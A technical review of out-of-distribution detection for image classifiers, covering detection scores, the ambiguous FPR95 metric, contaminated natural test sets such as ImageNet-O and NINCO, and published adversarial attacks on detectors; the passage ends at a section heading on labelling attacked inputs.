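# Natural and adversarially perturbed inputs in robust out-of-distribution detection

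## How out-of-distribution detectors work and are scored

An image classifier assigns every picture it receives to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the picture belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges whether an input belongs to any of those classes, so that the system can ignore the classifier's label if it does not. Researchers test detectors on pictures from outside the training classes, both unaltered and altered to make the detector accept them. A detector can do very well on the unaltered pictures and still do very badly on the altered ones.

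*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a mailbox. Traffic signs are in-distribution (ID) inputs for this classifier, and the mailbox is an OOD input. If the detector flags the mailbox as OOD, the system discards the photograph. In this example, a small change to the pixels makes the detector miss the mailbox, and the classifier labels it "speed limit 70". The original photograph is a natural OOD input, and the altered one is an attacked OOD input.

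### The score and the threshold

A detector assigns each input x a single number, the OOD score s(x), and a higher score means x is more likely to be OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the field, treats x as OOD if s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and as ID otherwise.

The simplest score is computed from the classifier's own output. The classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the negative of the largest probability as the OOD score. If the sign classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.97 for a real sign and 0.45 for the mailbox, the scores are −0.97 and −0.45, and any threshold between them separates the two pictures.

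Neural networks often give confident answers for kinds of input they have never seen, so researchers have looked for better scores. The energy score is −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines a version of the energy score with two other signals from the same classifier. Chen and colleagues instead train the classifier with one extra class for outliers and use the probability of that class as the score.

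### FPR95 and AUROC

A low threshold catches more mailboxes but also rejects more genuine signs. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, therefore measures errors on OOD inputs while holding the acceptance rate for ID inputs fixed. The tester sets τ so that 95% of ID test inputs score below it, then counts the share of OOD inputs that also score below it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition. It treats ID inputs as the "positives", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. A lower FPR95 is better. A detector whose scores carry no information accepts about 95% of OOD inputs too, so the no-skill value is 95%, not 50%.

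AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input has a higher score than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counting as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

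The same improvement can look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used crops from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as OOD inputs. Their detector, ODIN, cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, an eightfold drop, while AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%.

### New classes and changed appearance

An input can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of thing, which is called semantic shift, or because it shows a known thing in an unusual way, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class, while night-time driving is a covariate shift. At night, the categories may all be familiar, but the system may recognise them less well. *Beyond Binary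 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more formally as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels given an input unchanged. Semantic shift ranges from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, to far-OOD inputs, which do not.

Papers disagree about whether a detector should flag both semantic and covariate shift, partly because they define OOD differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts covariate shift as a type of OOD shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. This report follows their usage, so a mailbox is OOD in any weather, and a speed-limit sign under snow is still ID.

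*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors rely heavily on changes in appearance, even though they are meant to find new classes. This works when the OOD pictures also look very different from the training pictures, but it makes detectors wrongly reject a familiar class that merely looks different. A low FPR95 may therefore partly measure how different the two sets of pictures look.

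The same scheme covers attacks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, as covariate shift, alongside changes of style. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) treat attacked OOD inputs as shifted on both axes. An attacked mailbox, for example, belongs to a new class and has altered pixels. The alteration does not turn the mailbox into a sign, so the right answer is still "OOD" and a tester can still count an acceptance as an error.

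### From natural to attacked testing

On natural inputs the false positive rate is a plain average. Each OOD input counts as 1 if the detector accepts it and as 0 if not. For attacked inputs the tester first fixes a perturbation set Ω(x), which contains all the changes an attacker may make to the input x. Chen and colleagues then define the false positive rate as an average of maxima. With the score and threshold from above, it reads:

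$$\mathrm{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbf{1}\{s(x+\delta) < \tau\}\right]$$

Here Q is the distribution of OOD inputs, δ is a change to the picture, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each picture after seeing it. A picture counts as an error if some allowed change brings its score below τ.

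If Ω(x) contains only "no change", the formula gives the natural false positive rate. Adding perturbations to Ω(x) can raise the maximum but never lower it, so for a fixed detector and threshold the worst-case rate is at least as high as the natural one.

Chen and colleagues leave the ID inputs unaltered, so the attacker cannot influence a threshold that the tester sets on them. Karunanayake and colleagues also require a robust detector to keep accepting ID inputs that an attacker has altered to look OOD. Both definitions concern attacks on the detector, which are a different test from attacks on the classifier.

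The tester usually defines Ω(x) by setting a budget ε and allowing every change whose size, under some norm, is at most ε. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker can move all of them at once, each in whichever direction helps. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Neither kind of budget fixes how far the OOD score will move, since this depends on how steeply the score responds to changes in the pixels.

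Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they search for the one that lowers the OOD score most. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Karunanayake and colleagues describe it for attacks on a classifier, but it needs only a different objective to work against a detector. PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture. It then computes the gradient of the OOD score, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the score, and moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers it. If the result is outside the permitted region, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted picture. It repeats the gradient step and any needed projection many times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler relative that takes only one signed step, of the full size ε. Either method can miss the best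 change, so the measured false positive rate may be lower than the true maximum.

ODIN uses almost the same step as an attacker, but to help detection. Before scoring each input, Liang and colleagues perturb it by one signed-gradient step that makes the classifier more confident. On natural images, this step tends to affect ID inputs more than OOD inputs, which widens the gap between their scores. An attacker perturbs only the OOD input.

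### A worked example

Suppose a detector's ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with means 0 and 3, and both have standard deviation 1. The threshold is 1.645, since 95% of ID scores lie below it. This is 1.355 standard deviations below the OOD mean, so about 9% of OOD scores also fall below the threshold, and FPR95 is about 9%. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD score exceeds a random ID score. The difference between the two scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is about 98%.

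If an attacker now lowers every OOD score by 2, the OOD mean drops to 1, below the threshold. FPR95 rises to about 74%, and AUROC falls to about 76%. At the working threshold, the detector accepts roughly three in four mailboxes as in-distribution, even though its AUROC might suggest it is only mediocre.

If the attacker can also raise every ID score by 2, the ID mean becomes 2, above the OOD mean of 1, and AUROC falls to about 24%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

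| Case | Mean ID score | Mean OOD score | OOD inputs accepted at 1.645 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3 | 9% | 98% |
| Attack lowers OOD scores by 2 | 0 | 1 | 74% | 76% |
| Attack also raises ID scores by 2 | 2 | 1 | 74% | 24% |

The share of accepted OOD inputs is the same in the last two rows because the threshold has not moved, but the detector now rejects about 64% of the genuine signs instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 3.645 would let the detector accept 95% of the attacked signs again, but it would also accept more than 99% of the attacked mailboxes.

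Measured attacks can have a far larger effect than a shift of 2. Chen and colleagues attacked Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues that trains a classifier on additional outlier images to make it less confident on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 rose from 3.66% to 99.94% and its AUROC fell from 98.82% to 0.34%. An AUROC near zero means that the detector scores nearly every attacked OOD input as more familiar than nearly every real ID input, whereas random scores would give 50%. If the scores were normal with equal standard deviations, as in the example, this fall in AUROC would take a shift of about seven standard deviations. This estimate is rough because real scores need not be normal and attacks move some inputs further than others.

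### Two thresholds under one name

The name FPR95 is used for two different measures. Liang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Karunanayake and colleagues, and *In or Out?* set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, Gursoy and Mansard in *TriScore*, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, set it so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then report the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. A detector without skill gets about 95% on either measure, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one was used.

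In the worked example, the two versions of FPR95 agree only because both distributions have the same width. If the natural OOD scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 and everything else stayed the same, FPR95 would be about 25% with the threshold set on ID inputs and about 61% with it set on OOD inputs, even though both calculations use the same scores.

The versions also differ under attack. A threshold set on OOD inputs is computed from the attacked scores, so it falls with them, and the harm appears as false alarms on genuine signs. A real system could not set its threshold this way, because the operator would need the attacker's images in advance. Gursoy and Mansard note that their FPR95 generally differs from a fixed ID operating point, and they recommend that deployed systems use a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs.

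Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers citing one another switch between versions of FPR95 without explanation. They propose the names FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD, after the group that counts as positive. A paper that states its positive class can still leave the version unclear. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, defines OOD inputs as positive but describes its FPR at the point where the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Software libraries also differ. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD inputs as positive, whereas the evaluation code of the `detectors` library computes its false positive rate with ID inputs as positive.

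FPR95 figures from different papers can't be safely compared, even for the same method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9% for the plain softmax score and 9.5% after Outlier Exposure, while Chen and colleagues report 50.54% and 3.66%. The papers use different networks, OOD image sets and thresholds, and a reader can't tell from the figures alone how much each difference contributes.

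AUROC avoids this problem, since it stays the same whichever group counts as positive, provided the score changes direction too. It cannot replace FPR95, because a deployed detector uses one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. Gursoy and Mansard compared two detectors, TriScore and PRO, on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. PRO searches around each input for the change that most lowers its OOD score. TriScore had a better AUROC than PRO (62.11% against 60.39%) but a worse OOD-based FPR95 (88.64% against 77.83%).

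## Natural test sets and how their difficulty is graded

Researchers usually build a natural OOD set from images that others collected for another purpose. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as ID data and takes its OOD images from four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), Places and SUN (scenes), and Textures.

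A tester can also hold out classes from a larger collection. ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, so the classes outside the 1,000 can supply OOD images. The same process collected both groups, so their images look alike in style, and a detector can rely less on differences unrelated to class.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD sets

Borrowed datasets tend to give far-OOD inputs, and held-out classes tend to give near-OOD ones. For example, ImageNet-1K has a triceratops class but no T. rex class, so a picture of a T. rex is OOD but looks much like a training image (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*). Textures, scenes and synthetic blobs, by contrast, differ from the training images in many ways at once, and a detector can spot some of them from local image statistics alone.

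There are several ways to judge how near a class is to the training classes. The Semantic Shift Benchmark sorts 2,000 held-out classes into an easy and a hard half by their distance from the training classes in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Other sets rely on a curator's judgement. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-20, a set of 20 classes that a curator picked because they are similar in meaning to the ten classes of the training set ImageNet-10.

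Both methods grade the classes without using any detector's results, and a detector's errors need not follow the grades. *In or Out?* tested this on images very unlike the training photographs, using 17 "unit tests", which are sets of simple synthetic images such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A camera fault can easily produce a black image. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as ID. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, lie from those of the training classes. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, this detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while the plain softmax score accepted none of them. Yet the Mahalanobis detector was part of the study's best combination on natural photographs.

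### Training classes in OOD sets

A natural OOD set is only valid if its images really are OOD. Zhu and colleagues say the categories in their four OOD datasets do not overlap with ImageNet-1K. *In or Out?* checked this assumption for twelve commonly used sets by inspecting 400 random images from each, and found objects from the training classes in all twelve.

| OOD test set for ImageNet-1K | Images that show a training class |
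|---|---|
| Places (subset) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 held-out ImageNet classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, four overlapping classes removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. The rest comes from objects in the images that the labels don't name. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, which are a training class, and a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate. Removing overlapping labels does not remove the zebras, which is why Textures still had 20.0% contamination after an earlier team deleted four classes.

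Contamination raises the measured false positive rate, because accepting an image of a training class, such as a zebra, is counted as an error even though it is correct. Suppose a share p of the test set shows training classes. If the detector accepts a share a of those images and has a true false positive rate of F on the rest, the measured rate is pa + (1 − p)F. A perfect detector (F = 0) that accepted the contaminated images as often as ordinary ID images (a = 95%) would still have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places.

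The error can also make a weaker detector look better than a stronger one. Suppose 60% of a set is contaminated. A strong detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images and 10% of the real OOD images, so its measured false-positive rate is 61%. A weak one accepts 50% and 30%, so its measured rate is 42%. *In or Out?* shows this effect in real images. In one, a vision transformer (ViT) recognised a pole, which is a training class, beside an empty desert road, and this counted as a false positive. The weaker ResNet-50 had low confidence in the same picture, which counted as a correct rejection. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false positives contained a training class. Removing the contaminated images improved the Mahalanobis detector's results more than the softmax score's on each of the four sets compared.

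*In or Out?* therefore introduced NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. These classes were chosen to fit none of the 1,000 training labels, even under a generous reading of the label. Every image was then checked by hand and removed if a training class was even partly visible, if there was any doubt, or if the OOD object was missing. The paper argues that this step can't be automated for a challenging set, since the filter would have to be a detector that already solves the problem. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes another manually curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

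With clean classes, it is possible to see which ones are hard. The best detector on NINCO, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, a species that networks often label "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which networks confuse with bagels. The fur seals are clearly near-OOD, but the images contain enough information to distinguish them from sea lions, since a ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

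An average over classes hides this spread. On one ViT, the largest logit beat the softmax score on average, but most of the gain came from the easier classes, and on the hardest ones the two scores did about equally well. The average also depends on which classes the curators included. *In or Out?* states that its classes were not chosen at random, because there is no list of everything a deployed system might meet from which to draw.

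### ImageNet-O and selection against a model

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-O hard by selecting images that a classifier got wrong. They started from ImageNet-21K (which they call ImageNet-22K), removed the ImageNet-1K classes, and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. They kept the images that it assigned to a training class with high confidence, then selected 2,000 visually clear ones by hand. They used 200 of the 1,000 training classes as the ID classes for the test.

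The images in ImageNet-O, which tests detectors, are unaltered, so they are natural OOD inputs. They are also adversarial, because Hendrycks and colleagues searched for images that would mislead a detector, a method they call adversarial filtration. The researchers used the same method to build ImageNet-A, a companion set for testing classifiers, from 7,500 images that belong to training classes but that ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong.

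Filtration acts on a different part of the false positive rate from an attack. An attacker who perturbs images leaves the distribution Q of OOD inputs alone and searches the perturbation set Ω(x) around each one. With filtration, Ω(x) contains only "no change", and it is Q that moves. If g is the detector used for filtering, with score s_g and cutoff t, the error rate of another detector f with threshold τ_f becomes, before any hand-picking:

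$$\mathrm{FPR}_f = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[\, s_f(x) < \tau_f \mid s_g(x) < t \,\right]$$

This rate is 100% for g whenever t is no higher than g's own threshold, so g's failure on the set is not a finding. If the errors of f were independent of those of g, filtering would not change the rate for f. That rate rises only to the extent that the two detectors tend to accept the same OOD images.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a large overlap between the scores of in-distribution and OOD images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises what share of the images a detector flags are actually OOD as it catches more of the OOD images. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test, here about 16.7%. The softmax score reached 16.2% on a ResNet-50 and 16.1% on a DenseNet-121, which played no part in selecting the images. Larger and newer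 networks did better, but DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached only 24.8%.

Results from later models weaken the case for ImageNet-O as a general measure of difficulty. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it. ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well. They conclude that the set is strongly biased against ResNet-50 with a softmax score. Other networks can still share many of ResNet-50's errors, but a low score on ImageNet-O partly reflects how much a model resembles the one used to choose the images.

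Filtering for high confidence also raises the contamination rate, because a good classifier will be confident about an image that accidentally contains a training class. Suppose 5% of the candidate images contain a training class, and the classifier is confident on 80% of those and on 4% of the rest. After filtering, slightly more than half of the remaining images are contaminated, and human reviewers have to find them all. Reviewers evidently removed many from ImageNet-O, since its contamination rate of 20.2% is at the low end for sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, but that is still high for a set meant to contain only classifier failures.

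Whether ImageNet-O images are OOD for a network also depends on its training data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached an AUPR of 21.9%, but ImageNet-21K includes ImageNet-O's source images. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against such pretraining for this test. *In or Out?* looked for a similar advantage on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference, so the size of the effect is unclear.

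### Grading classes for the model under test

Galil and colleagues respond to the bias in ImageNet-O by building a separate test for each model. They count an OOD class as hard for a given classifier and score if the classifier tends to be confident about it, as measured by that score. They explicitly do not look for one objective criterion of hardness.

They again take OOD images from ImageNet-21K. They remove the training classes and any broader or narrower versions of them, so they remove "bear" because "brown bear" is a training class. They also remove duplicates under a different identifier and classes that usually appear together with a training class, such as "pool table" with "pool ball". Each remaining class needs at least 200 images. They use 150 of these to estimate how hard the class is and keep the other 50 for the test.

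The next step is to run the model f on the 150 estimation images of each class y and average its confidence κ:

$$\mathrm{severity}(y \mid f, \kappa) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in \mathrm{est}(y)} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

Higher confidence means a lower OOD score, so a class with a severity of 0.8 is harder to detect than one with 0.3. The method then sorts the classes from lowest to highest severity and slides a window of 1,000 classes, the number of training classes, along the list. This avoids an infeasible search through the more than 10^1722 ways to pick 1,000 classes out of 20,000.

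Eleven evenly spaced windows become severity levels 0 to 10. If 10,000 OOD classes survived the filtering, level 0 would hold the 1,000 easiest, level 5 would hold classes 4,501 to 5,500, and level 10 the 1,000 hardest. The tester computes AUROC at each level, using the 50 held-back images of each class against the ImageNet validation set. These images are kept separate from the ones used to grade difficulty because a class can look hard by chance in one sample, and testing on the same sample would count that chance result again.

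For the 525 models, AUROC fell steadily from level 0 to level 10, where it was close to chance. The same class often landed at very different levels for different models. Most classes appeared at each of the eleven levels for at least one model, which Galil and colleagues take as evidence that hardness is usually subjective. One exception is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch butterfly, a training class. Every model they studied labelled more than half of the viceroys "monarch".

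Grading also reveals differences that a single average would hide. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, beat 96% of the other models on AUROC averaged over all levels but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that CLIP's performance drops because the names of similar classes share words, as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" do. Switching from the softmax score to ODIN raised the AUROC of the best ViT by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, while some other models got worse as severity rose.

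The models' ranking was stable across neighbouring levels but much less so across the whole range. The rank correlation was 0.99 between levels 4 and 5, 0.58 between levels 5 and 10, and only 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. Galil and colleagues say a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. That seems right for the middle of the range, but testing on level 10 itself is better for someone who cares about the hardest inputs.

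Although each model gets its own test, Galil and colleagues argue that two models' results can be compared at level 10. Suppose model A scores higher on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's hardest classes. A's hardest classes are by construction the worst for it, so A should do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, and therefore beats B on them. A mirror-image argument works at level 0, but no such argument covers the levels in between.

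The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on every ID image. On one OOD class its confidence is always 0.8, so the severity is 0.8, but AUROC is 100% because every OOD image scores below every ID image. On another class, half the images get 0.95 and half get 0.3, so the severity is lower, at 0.625, but AUROC is only 50%. Real confidence values are less extreme, so the argument may still hold approximately.

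Contamination is a more serious problem for the hardest level. *In or Out?* found training classes in 38.2% of the images it sampled from this benchmark (COOD in the table above), including oranges and orange trees, although "orange" is a training class. A good model assigns such images high confidence, so the grading probably moves them towards level 10. An OOD set of only ordinary ID images would give an AUROC of 50%, so some of the near-chance performance at level 10 may come from images that are not OOD.

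### Measures of a whole OOD set

Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, propose three measures of an OOD set that can be computed without using any detector's score. Some detectors learn from example outliers, and training on a well-chosen OOD set should help them reject other kinds of outlier too. The measures are meant to predict which sets will give this benefit, without training a new network on each one. They require a classifier trained on the ID classes, so their values can change with that classifier.

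Softmax-based entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads the OOD images over its classes. If p_k is the share of OOD images that the classifier assigns to class k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k. With ten classes, the entropy reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.3, when each class receives a tenth of the images. If the classifier labels half the images "ship" and half "truck", the entropy is log 2, about 0.7.

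To compute the coverage ratio, the method finds the four ID images whose features are most similar to those of each OOD image. The ratio is the share of all ID images that appear at least once among these neighbours. A high ratio means that the OOD images surround much of the training data instead of clustering beside one part of it. Coverage distance is the average distance from an OOD image to its four ID neighbours. Abbasi and colleagues first look for sets with high entropy and a high coverage ratio, and if sets are similar on both measures, they prefer the one with the smaller coverage distance.

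They tested the choice of OOD set by adding a "reject" class to a network and training it on one set at a time. For CIFAR-10, the measures favoured CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and ranked SVHN, which shows house numbers, last among the natural sets. The network trained on CIFAR-100 rejected 85% of OOD images on average, while the one trained on SVHN rejected 21%. The CIFAR-100 network also wrongly rejected 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

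The measures predicted results less accurately for a second kind of detector, which is trained to give low-confidence predictions on outliers instead of placing them in an extra class. CIFAR-100, the predicted best training set, again gave the lowest average false positive rate, 26%. But SVHN, the predicted worst, gave 75%, slightly better than the 77% from iSUN, a set of scene images. The study covers only three ID tasks with a handful of OOD sets each, so it supports using the measures to find a good training set more than using them to rank all the candidates.

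None of this shows that the measures can grade a test set. Entropy would misgrade the viceroy butterflies, because classifiers assign most of them to one class. Their entropy is therefore low, yet they are among the hardest OOD images known for ImageNet. Coverage distance is closer to the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD, and Abbasi and colleagues found that it tracked rejection in one experiment. They altered ID images with FGSM steps of increasing size, computed on a different network. Larger steps moved the images further from the training data, and a network trained on the favoured OOD set rejected more of them. Those images still belonged to the training classes, so the result is weak evidence about natural OOD sets.

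### Choosing an image and changing one

An adversary could also use filtration, by collecting natural images and submitting, unaltered, the ones that a detector accepts. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) examined how well this would work for an adversary who also wants the classifier to assign a particular label with high confidence.

One study tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with OOD images from five sources, using 1,000 images for each target class. For each source, it averaged the network's confidence in the target class over the images and reported the lowest and highest averages across the ten classes. For unaltered handwritten digits, the averages ranged from 0.00 for one class to 0.62 for another. For ImageNet photographs, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.29. Random noise gave the widest range, from 0.00 to 0.97. After a PGD attack with an L∞ budget,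 the average was at least 0.99 for every class and every source.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that an adversary limited to unaltered images has no control over the label and may be unable to reach some classes, while one who perturbs images can reach any class with high confidence. The claim about perturbed images is well supported. The claim about unaltered images describes a typical image better than the best image a patient adversary could find. If 1,000 images have an average confidence of 0.01, up to 11 of them could still have a confidence of 0.9, and a real adversary could search millions. ImageNet-O shows that such a search can succeed when any training class will do, but not that it can reach every class.

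Intent alone therefore doesn't separate natural from attacked inputs. The images in ImageNet-O were chosen to fool a detector, which is also the aim of a PGD attack, but they are natural because they were left unaltered. Alteration alone doesn't make an input attacked either, since blur and other common corruptions change pixels without anyone meaning to mislead a model. An attacked OOD input requires both the intent and the change. Selection can only find errors that already exist among the available pictures, whereas an attacker can start from a picture that the detector correctly rejects and turn it into one that it accepts.

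## What the attack targets and how an attacked input should be labelled

An attacker can alter an image to fool either the detector or the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two attacks on the detector. An outlier attack alters an OOD input, such as a mailbox, so that the detector accepts it. The classifier then labels the mailbox "stop sign", and a car might brake for it. An inlier attack alters an ID input, such as a real stop sign, so that the detector rejects it and the car ignores it. A classifier attack also alters an ID input, but it makes the classifier assign the wrong label, such as "speed limit 70" for the stop sign.

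All three attacks can use PGD with the same budget but differ in the quantity that PGD raises or lowers. The table gives this quantity for a detector that uses the softmax score. In the table, p_k is the probability of class k, K is the number of classes and y is the correct class.

| Attack | Starting picture | Quantity the attacker moves | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier attack | Mailbox (OOD) | Lowers the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k | The detector accepts the mailbox |
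| Inlier attack | Stop sign (ID) | Lowers −(1/K) Σ log p_k | The detector rejects the sign |
| Classifier attack | Stop sign (ID) | Raises −log p_y | The classifier mislabels the sign |

Lowering the entropy gives one class nearly all the probability, no matter which class it is. The inlier attack raises the entropy by pushing all K probabilities towards 1/K. "Stop" may remain the most probable class after an inlier attack, but the detector rejects the sign because no class has a high probability any more. A classifier attack can make the network assign 99% probability to "speed limit 70", and the softmax detector then gives the altered sign an in-distribution score at least as high as the original's.

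Karunanayake and colleagues divide the field along these lines. Their term "robust OOD detection" covers outlier and inlier attacks, and the detector must be correct for every input and every change within the budget. "Unified robustness" covers classifier attacks together with natural OOD inputs, and one method must handle both. It can either keep the classifier's label correct under attack while detecting unaltered OOD inputs, or detect attacked and OOD inputs in the same way. The method does not have to withstand an attack on the detector itself.

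The survey argues for unified robustness mostly on practical grounds, since a single defence needs fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two. It adds that some earlier methods detect both kinds of input but need different parameters for each. An operator who does not know which kind will arrive would have to run both versions and would lose part of the saving.

### Attacks on the detector with a budget of 1/255

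Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the strongest detectors of the time. One of them was the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its score is the distance from an input's features z to the nearest training class:

$$s(x) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the features usually vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.04, moving an input one unit away from the class average adds 0.25 to the distance along the first feature and 25 along the second. Lee and colleagues' full version also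 combines distances from several layers and perturbs the input slightly before scoring, as ODIN does.

Fort used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a near-OOD task. The network was a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. For the outlier attack, Fort took up to 30 small signed-gradient steps on each of 128 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the AUROC at an L∞ change of 1/255.

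| Detector | AUROC, natural | AUROC, attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis detector takes the input's distance to each class and subtracts its distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, which leaves only the class-specific part. The CLIP detector compares an image with the names of the ID and OOD classes, but having the OOD names in advance did not protect it from the attack. Averaging the relative Mahalanobis scores of two networks helped more, raising the AUROC under attack to 78.64%.

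Fort demonstrated the inlier attack on a single image, a photograph of a crab, which is a CIFAR-100 class. Its Mahalanobis score was about 1,000, near the middle of the ID range. A small perturbation raised it to about 2,800, the typical score of a CIFAR-10 image. This shows that the score can move in both directions, but Fort did not measure how often the inlier attack works at 1/255.

The large drops in the table also depend on which version of the image the attacker can change. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, but the network takes images of 384 by 384, so Fort enlarged them before attacking them. This gave the attack 442,368 values to change, 144 times as many as in the originals. When Fort attacked the small images before enlarging them, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only to 93.11% and the relative Mahalanobis detector's to 90.13%. The stronger attack therefore requires an attacker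 who can submit high-resolution images.

The attack also worked on a task that is easier with natural inputs, where the OOD images were house numbers from SVHN. The Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, lower than its score under attack on the near-OOD task. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD tasks may be more vulnerable, which seems appropriately cautious for a comparison of two datasets.

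### Two rules for the same image

Researchers agree that the mailbox is still OOD after an outlier attack and that the stop sign is still ID after an inlier attack. They disagree about how to label inputs altered by classifier attacks.

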